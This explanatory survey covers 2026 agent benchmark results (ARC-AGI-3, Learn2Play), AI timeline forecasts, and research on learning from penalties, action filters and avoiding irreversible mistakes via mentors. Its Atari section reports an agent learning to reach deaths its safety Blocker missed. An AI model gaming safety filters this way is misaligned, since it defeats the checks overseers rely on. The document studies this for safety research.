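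When the test appeared, the score for each level was

(human player's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needed 100 actions where the person needed 10 would therefore score 1%, even though it had solved the level. The cap also means that a perfect score can show that an agent matches that player but not that it is better.

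The best scores rose quickly in 2026. In this table, the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the commentator Alberto, and the others come from ARC Prize, OpenAI and The Decoder.

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
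| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in that set-up, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for one that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses older material when there is too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings if a company offers them to all its users and didn't develop them for the test. He ruled out software that contains knowledge of the test.

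The standard set-up treats all models alike, which makes it useful for comparing models from different companies. Letting a model keep its reasoning seems fairer when comparing it with people, because a person remembers why they made their last move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning.

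Several other models have since reached or come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 later that month. These scores are not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7% because the set-up matters so much. Many other models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test, which uses static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

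Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, where Claude Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on the genre. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore strong evidence that the best agents now match people at this kind of puzzle, but weaker evidence that they would do so in any unfamiliar environment.

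### Learning over several attempts

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 text games with new rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. Players had five or ten attempts at each game to work out its rules. Agents could keep records of earlier attempts, but their weights stayed fixed. In half the games, details such as the characters or the menu changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same.

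The researchers compared agents with 21 to 30 college students per game. A score of 100 is the best known or estimated result. Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that connect a model to its tools.

| Player | Best attempt | Average of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
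| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The top row combines the best student's score in each game, which the researchers picked after seeing the scores, so it may not describe any one person. The best agents did far better than the average student and had higher averages than even the top row. Part of their advantage came from writing programs to work out hidden rules, while the students couldn't use code.

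The best students' one apparent advantage was that they varied their strategies more. In games that stayed the same between attempts, Li and colleagues compared the top three students in each game with Opus 5, which was tested with six methods of remembering earlier attempts. The similarity between one attempt's actions and the next was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, against 22% for the agents.

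The second difference is less convincing than it looks. The students made 13 recoveries out of 39 and the agents 52 out of 238, so the gap could easily be chance. The researchers selected the students for their high best scores, which makes new personal bests more likely. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code, the strongest set-up they tested.

An agent can get stuck by generalising too far from one failure. In a game about combining gems, Opus 5 saw a combination fail and concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. Another system for storing experience, using the same model, turned a single failure into a rule against many untried combinations, including one that would have worked. Keeping the full record of earlier attempts sometimes worked better than summarising it, because the agent could recheck the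 evidence and revise its conclusions.

People can also stop exploring too soon. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, the two best students ran 40 and 17 tests in their first attempts, but at most one test between them in each of their last two attempts. Agents have no obvious reason to get bored. If developers could get them to question their early conclusions, the top students' remaining lead might disappear.

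### Why experts give such different dates

Forecasts of when machines will surpass people across cognitive tasks differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. Metaculus asks its users about "weakly general" AI, which would pass a set of tests that includes a conversation, a school exam and a video game. It also asks about the first "general" AI, which would have to pass harder tests and assemble a model car.

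*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much more demanding definition, under which AI must be better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be automated.

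| Who was asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Top forecasters, 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts, 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

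The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The researchers expect machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But an occupation is a collection of tasks, so the first ability should bring the second. Their answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded, which is a reason not to rely much on any single date.

The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks mostly measure tasks that are easy to score, while the institute's definition includes every mainly non-physical job. Someone could therefore have predicted the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 and still reasonably expect people to outperform AI in some occupations until 2050.

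## How does an agent learn from negative reward?

The most direct way to train an agent to avoid costly mistakes is to penalise it for making them. A penalty makes the action less likely next time, but the agent still has to find out what to do instead, and it has to make the mistake before it can learn from it.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a vase in a narrow corridor. Its policy gives each possible action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

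pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

In the policy-gradient method, the robot tries an action s, and training then changes the scores:

Δzₛ = η · A · (1 − pₛ) for the action it tried

Δzᵢ = −η · A · pᵢ for every other action

Here η sets the size of the step, and A is the advantage, which compares the result with the average, as in GRPO. The advantage can therefore have a different sign from the reward. An action that earns 5 points has a negative advantage if the average is 8, and one that loses 10 points has a positive advantage if the average is a loss of 20.

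This table shows the effect of one update from the same starting point, with η = 1 and an advantage of −1 for a penalty or +1 for a reward.

| Action | Before | Penalise pushing past | Penalise waiting | Reward going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push past the vase | 60% | 44% | 71% | 32% |
| Go round it | 30% | 44% | 26% | 59% |
| Wait for help | 10% | 12% | 3% | 9% |

Penalising the push lowers its probability by 16 percentage points. Going round gains 14 of them and waiting gains only two. The other actions' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the freed probability goes to whichever of them the robot already favoured. If waiting is right, this penalty barely helps. A good action with a probability of one in a million would gain almost nothing.

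Penalising the unlikely action has a stranger result. Going round becomes less likely, although the robot didn't try it. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, show that for small steps the probability of an untried action changes by about

Δpᵢ = η · A · pᵢ · (C − pₛ − pᵢ)

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the example C is 0.46, and the probabilities of waiting and going round add up to 0.4. The bracket is therefore positive, and a negative advantage makes going round less likely. *SPS* (2026) describes this "squeezing effect" in language models, where penalties on unlikely words concentrate the probability on the likeliest one. Penalties can therefore strengthen a bad habit if they mostly fall on the alternatives to it.

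Long tasks also make it hard to tell which action deserves the penalty. An airline agent might look up the right booking, read the rules correctly and then refund the wrong customer. If training penalises the whole run, the correct steps also become less likely. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that when a model makes several attempts at the same task, the updates from successes and failures partly cancel on the steps they share. Training on one attempt per task loses this benefit. As a partial remedy, the paper tests penalising only the words the model was most uncertain about in a failed run.

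### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto use a small grid to show how the same penalty can lead to two different learned behaviors. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, with a cliff along the edge between them. The agent loses one point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. It explores by picking a random direction 10% of the time.

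They compare two methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in position s, and both adjust the estimate after each move towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + the highest Q at the next position

Sarsa: reward + the Q of the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the agent moves to a square beside the cliff, where the best next action is worth −5. Stepping off is worth about −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for walking the course again. Q-learning's target is −1 − 5 = −6, however often the agent falls. Sarsa's target includes the falls. A random step goes over the edge 2.5% of the time, so if the other random steps cost little, the target averages

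−1 − 0.975 × 5 − 0.025 × 113 ≈ −8.7

Those extra 2.7 points apply at every square along the edge, so a detour is worthwhile. The online tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* gives the two path lengths as about 13 and 17 moves. The average returns in the last row are calculated for agents that keep to these paths on the standard grid of four rows and 12 columns.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
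| Path | Along the edge | Through the top of the grid |
| Length | 13 moves | 17 moves |
| Return without random moves | −13 | −17 |
| Average return with 10% random moves | about −50 | about −22 |

Zhong's *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* found that Q-learning learned the better path but got worse results while exploring, and that Sarsa took the longer, more cautious route.

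Sarsa keeps away from the cliff because of its own random moves. If its designers gradually reduced these to zero, it would end up on the edge too. Q-learning ignores only the risk from exploration. It would account for a slippery floor, because slips would also affect the results of its best actions. Which method is better at avoiding mistakes depends on whether mistakes during training matter.

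### Training on wrong answers only

Language models also learn from penalties when they train on problems with checkable answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of reward and penalty. Models wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. One copy of a model trained only on its correct solutions, which got a reward of +1, and another only on its wrong ones, which got −1. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion weights solved test problems in one attempt, and at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

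| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

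On MATH, the model that never trained on a correct solution got nearly all the benefit of ordinary training at one attempt and lost nothing at 256 attempts. The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence because AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. Still, the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found after reward training may come mostly from rewarding successes rather than penalising failures.

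The vase example suggests why this works. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so when a penalty made a wrong step less probable, much of the lost probability went to correct steps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalties refine what the model knows and don't introduce entirely new behaviour. They also report that performance declined when they continued this for hundreds of training steps.

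If that explanation is right, penalties alone should fail where the model has no good alternatives, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they do. Training only on wrong answers raised a similar model's score on a mathematics test from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% from training on both correct and wrong answers. On unfamiliar logic puzzles, training only on wrong answers left the model's score at 1.5%. Training only on correct answers raised that score to 24.8%, and training on both raised it to 42.6%.

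Other researchers disagree about how much penalties add. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three models and concluded that training needs both successes and failures. One of their models eventually produced garbled text when trained only on failures. YSS and colleagues also found that training only on failures brought fast progress and then collapse, but in their experiments training only on successes matched or beat the usual methods and was more stable. Their method still uses failures indirectly because, as in GRPO, a success counts for more when most other attempts failed. This may be why successes alone worked better for them than for Tang and colleagues, though the models and tasks also differed.

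How much a model learns from a failure also depends on the type of failure. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers. When a model almost never succeeds, training can fail badly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was meant to write code edits. Within 30 training steps, its output became almost completely predictable, and it shrank to about four tokens (short pieces of text).

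A language-model agent can also see its failures without any training, because error messages become part of the text it reads, but this doesn't always help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on tool calls that had failed. With the failed call and its error message in the transcript, the models' preferred next action was exactly the same call 19% of the time, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call itself in the text, since language models tend to repeat what they have just read. In a test with computer programs, error messages made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but not by enough to cancel this tendency.

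### Why rare disasters are hard to learn from

A delivery robot might gain 0.2 points per trip by taking a shortcut that causes a crash once in 10,000 trips. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, crashes subtract only 0.1 points per trip on average, so the robot should take the shortcut. Its designers can change that by raising the penalty to 10,000 points. But the larger penalty doesn't give the robot more crashes to learn from. About 90% of the time, 1,000 trips will still contain no crash, and the shortcut will look like a pure gain.

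Testing has the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. An agent that fails exactly once in 10,000 trials on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures. If the designers then retrain the agent, the results no longer apply to the agent they plan to use.

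The problem also gets worse as an agent improves at avoiding a disaster, because it sees fewer examples of that disaster while training on everything else continues to change its network.

### Limiting the average or the worst outcomes

Instead of guessing the right penalty, designers can set a limit on harm. In constrained training, each action has a reward r and a separate cost c, and the aim is to

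maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

E means the average over many runs, d is the limit, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the average cost is below it. If training succeeds and the estimates are accurate, the final policy keeps its average cost within the limit, but the agent may exceed the limit many times during training.

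Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can cause severe damage in a single run, because the limit applies only to average damage. Like regret, this average can be the same for rare severe harm and frequent mild harm. With a limit of 1, a robot could cause 1 unit of damage in every run, or none in 99 runs and 100 units in the hundredth.

Averaging can also hide a failure within one run. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) point out in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* that safe moments can offset unsafe ones in a sum. If a danger score is above zero only when the robot has failed, scores of −1, −1, +1 and −1 add up to −2, which looks safe, but the maximum, +1, shows the failure. They therefore train part of their system on the maximum.

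Another remedy is to judge a policy by its worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk is the average result in the worst share of runs, such as the worst 10%. For the robot that causes damage of 100 once in 100 runs, the average damage over the worst ten runs is 10, so it would fail a limit of 1. But averaging over the worst 10% gives a rare disaster at most ten times the weight it has in the ordinary average. A disaster that causes damage of 1,000 once in 10,000 runs would add only 1 to this average. A smaller share, such as the worst 0.01%, would catch it, but designers would then need an enormous number of runs to estimate the result.

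### Blocking the action

An action filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces the dangerous ones. It can protect the agent in every run, including during training, but only from dangers it detects in time.

The classic experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), used three Atari video games. The researchers chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new agent play, blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe, and penalized the agent for it. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from them.

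Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties but could still carry out the actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could gain, so causing a catastrophe could never benefit an agent. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

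To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent attempted catastrophic actions that the Blocker then prevented. While training continued, it made about 12 attempts per 1,000 games. When they stopped training, this fell to three, and when they also made the agent always choose its most probable action, it fell to zero. Always choosing the most probable action while training continued didn't help. The agent was apparently forgetting what it had learned about the danger, as one would expect if an agent needs occasional disasters to remember how bad they are. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

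The Road Runner agent also showed how a filter can fail. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level and score more points, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the Blocker would miss. After 16 million frames of play with an early version of the Blocker, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to a corner and wait there for its pursuer. The Blocker's training data probably contained few examples like this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in that data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its earlier level but not to zero.

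Human labour was the other difficulty. The time a person must spend is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Training a filter is therefore fastest with an agent that makes many mistakes, but this is hard to arrange when the mistakes do real harm.

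All these catastrophes were also easy to prevent at the last moment. A person watching Pong can move the paddle back up, but often can't save a point the agent effectively lost several seconds earlier.

More recent robot systems automate more of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent decides when to take over from the robot's policy, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person stands by. Unlike the Blocker, this agent keeps learning as the robot's policy changes, which might help it handle new dangers but could also make it forget old ones.

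### Practising in simulation

A simulated robot can crash 10,000 times without breaking anything, and its designers can start it just short of failure as often as they like. This solves the shortage of failures to learn from, but the simulation's accuracy limits how well the agent learns.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues combine simulation with an action filter. They first train a safety policy in simulation, starting it in many different situations, until it is good at recovering from danger. A second policy then learns to reach new places. At each step, the system estimates whether the safety policy could still recover, based on the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. If recovery looks too doubtful, the safety policy takes over.

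Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the filter on a pole balanced on a moving cart and on a drone. Doing nothing makes the pole fall and the drone crash, so the filter has to act while recovery is still possible, which the Blocker in the Atari games didn't need to do. They report that the agents learned to reach much of the available space with very few mistakes, in contrast to ordinary training. They don't claim a guarantee, which would require strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy.

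Both stages of the experiment took place in simulation, so it doesn't show how well the safety policy would work on a real drone in gusty wind. The method also assumes that the same physics applies everywhere, so a drone that can recover in one place can recover in another. This assumption is reasonable for balancing a drone but much less so for dealing with people. Saunders and colleagues note that it is hard to simulate how people would change their behaviour in response to an AI system. An airline could let an agent practise on simulated customers, but the simulation might not include customers who find a way to get a refund twice.

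## Can an agent avoid a mistake it could make only once?

An agent can learn from a penalty only if it still works afterwards. A cleaning robot that bumps into a chair can do better next time, but one that falls down the stairs may not get another chance. An irreparable error is a mistake that causes a loss no later action can make up for. A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave after entering, such as the lower floor for a robot that cannot climb stairs. Many theorems show that a learning agent will eventually do nearly as well as possible, but most assume that there are no traps.

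### Why theorists assume that agents can recover

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some researchers reset the agent at the start of each episode. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Still others compare the agent only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. By that last standard, the robot at the bottom of the stairs is performing perfectly, because no policy could get it back up.

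The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why theorists need some assumption. An agent has two actions and doesn't know which is better. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability q. Its expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)(T − 1) if action 1 is the good one and q(T − 1) if it is the bad one. At least one of these is (T − 1)/2 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls towards zero. If the agent could undo a bad choice, it would try both actions.

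### A falling risk can still add up

An obvious remedy is to explore less and less, but the result depends on how fast the risk falls. If the chance of disaster at step t is 1/t from step 2 on, the chance of surviving T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

If an agent's chance of disaster at step t is 1/t, starting from step 2, it has only one chance in 1,000 of surviving through step 1,000, even though the risk at that last step is 0.1%. If the chance of disaster is 1/t² instead, the chance of surviving through step T is (T + 1)/(2T), which never falls below one half. The risks add up to infinity in the first case and to about 0.64 in the second.

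An agent could therefore protect itself by exploring with probability 1/t², but after the first step it would explore less than once on average, and would probably miss most of what it needed to learn. Even a probability of 1/t, which can be too high for safety, can be too low for learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent exploring at this rate may miss opportunities that come up more and more rarely. For example, if an action is useful only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent has about a 29% chance of never exploring at any of them.

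An agent may survive for a long time before it makes a fatal mistake. If one exploratory action in 100 is fatal, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t has about an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, but its chance of surviving forever is zero.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that the conflict doesn't depend on the schedule. Their agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and never restarts. Its environment can be anything whose behaviour a computer program could calculate, including the probabilities of random events. The value V_π(h) is the reward that policy π can expect after a history h, averaged over the future with less weight on distant steps. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could have from that point. An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every computable environment,

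V*(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption about the true environment:

lim sup V_π(hₜ) < 1 with probability 1

This means that the agent's prospects do not keep coming arbitrarily close to perfect. It may still get the maximum reward now and then. Under this assumption, for any event E,

P(E happens or becomes inaccessible) = 1

"Inaccessible" means that, from some point on, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause E with at least some fixed probability. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because almost anything useful can also be dangerous. They note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a possible means of suicide.

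To see why the theorem holds, suppose that some action might destroy the agent, that the opportunity to take it keeps recurring, and that the agent takes it only five times. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the sixth attempt, then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one, it could get a value of 1 at every later opportunity by taking the action again, while its actual value stays below 1 because of the "No Heaven" assumption. The agent is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

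The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must take the action infinitely often. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which falls to zero as N grows. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of several steps. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

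### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and an agent with a working life of ten years might never reach it. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. A designer who knows that stairs are dangerous can forbid the robot to go near them, without having to consider a world where the sixth fall brings a great reward. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out.

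The theorem also doesn't cover Bayesian agents that stop exploring. Such an agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities with new evidence, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that this step never comes. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. At the start, trying action 1 once is worthwhile because it has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

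Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and still gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now 1 in 103. If it never pays, another attempt gives the agent nothing now and 0.5 afterwards, which is worth 0.45. The value of another attempt is therefore at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If that action starts giving reward at step 101, the agent will get half the reward it could have gotten from then on. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent because it can fail in this way. But the agent might still take a fatal action before it stops exploring.

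### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or system that it can ask which action to take. Mentee keeps probabilities for many possible environments and for many policies that the mentor might be following. Before each step, it estimates how much it would learn by handing over control for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over. It measures learning by adding up

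new probability × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

over all the hypotheses. With logarithms to base 2, going from 50–50 between two hypotheses to 90–10 is a gain of about 0.53 bits. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of handing over falls to zero. In the limit, it earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position.

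The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and one of the policies Mentee considered matched the mentor's exactly.

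Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. When it acts on its own predictions, it could still generalise badly and enter a trap. It also has to keep probabilities for every computable environment, which no real computer could do.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make the agent's own actions safer too. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy with the best result in the worst of those models. In this invented example, the agent can stick with a familiar action or try a new one:

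| Model | Probability | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 8% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

If β is 0.95, the agent considers only A and B, and it takes the new action because the worst result is 0.8. If β is 0.99, it also has to consider C, so it keeps to the familiar action.

This agent also asks a mentor when the mentor might do much better. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks with a probability that falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. For an event E that has never happened, let w be the starting probability of a model that matches the real world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Then

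P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

The proof works because no evidence can count against this model more than against the truth until E happens. If β is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore finds something else to do or asks the mentor. Its designers don't need to define E or even think of it, which is a large advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But their set of models must be rich enough to include the one in which E ends all reward.

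The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a 99% chance that the agent never causes E. A long period under the mentor's control can reduce the pessimism required by making the true model more probable before the agent starts acting for itself. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models.

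The result also applies to good events. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first. It can still improve on its mentor in more modest ways. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

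### Keeping the total risk low

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid these calculations by having the agent compare its situation with earlier ones. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is to bring regret to zero as T grows, while asking the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. A low average risk isn't enough, because an agent with a 1% risk at each of 10,000 steps has practically no chance of surviving them all. A cap on average harm, as in constrained training, would be inadequate for the same reason.

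The agent never observes μₜ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices. To use them elsewhere, it needs an assumption called local generalisation. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one,

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking the mentor again, and L limits how quickly copying becomes less safe as the situations become less alike.

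Even this assumption is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any algorithm that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. Suppose situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. With L = 1, the wrong action adds an average risk of only 0.0025%. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess on at least roughly 900,000 steps and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about one in 77,000.

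The agent can avoid this problem if there is a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be learnable. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner would make only a limited number of mistakes before identifying the right policy, even if the situations came in the worst possible order. Another is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations don't cluster too heavily in any small region. A finite VC dimension means that the class cannot fit every possible pattern of answers once there are enough situations.

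Under either condition, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm succeeds by scoring the candidate policies against the mentor's answers, which limits how often it makes mistakes, and by asking for help in unfamiliar situations, which limits how much harm each mistake can do. As T grows, the total extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero.

### Deciding when to ask

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road, and it measures only how many seconds remain before the next car arrives. The mentor has demonstrated waiting when the gap was 3 seconds and crossing when it was 8 or 10 seconds. The robot picks an action using its best candidate policy, then finds the mentor's example of that action with the gap closest to the current one. If the two gaps differ by more than 1 second, the robot asks the mentor for help.

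| Gap now | Action under consideration | Nearest example of that action | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 s | Cross | 8 s | 0.5 s | Cross |
| 6.5 s | Cross | 8 s | 1.5 s | Ask |
| 3.4 s | Wait | 3 s | 0.4 s | Wait |
| 3.4 s | Cross | 8 s | 4.6 s | Ask |

In the last row, the robot has seen a very similar situation, but the mentor waited instead of crossing. That example gives the robot no reason to think crossing is safe, so it still has to ask.

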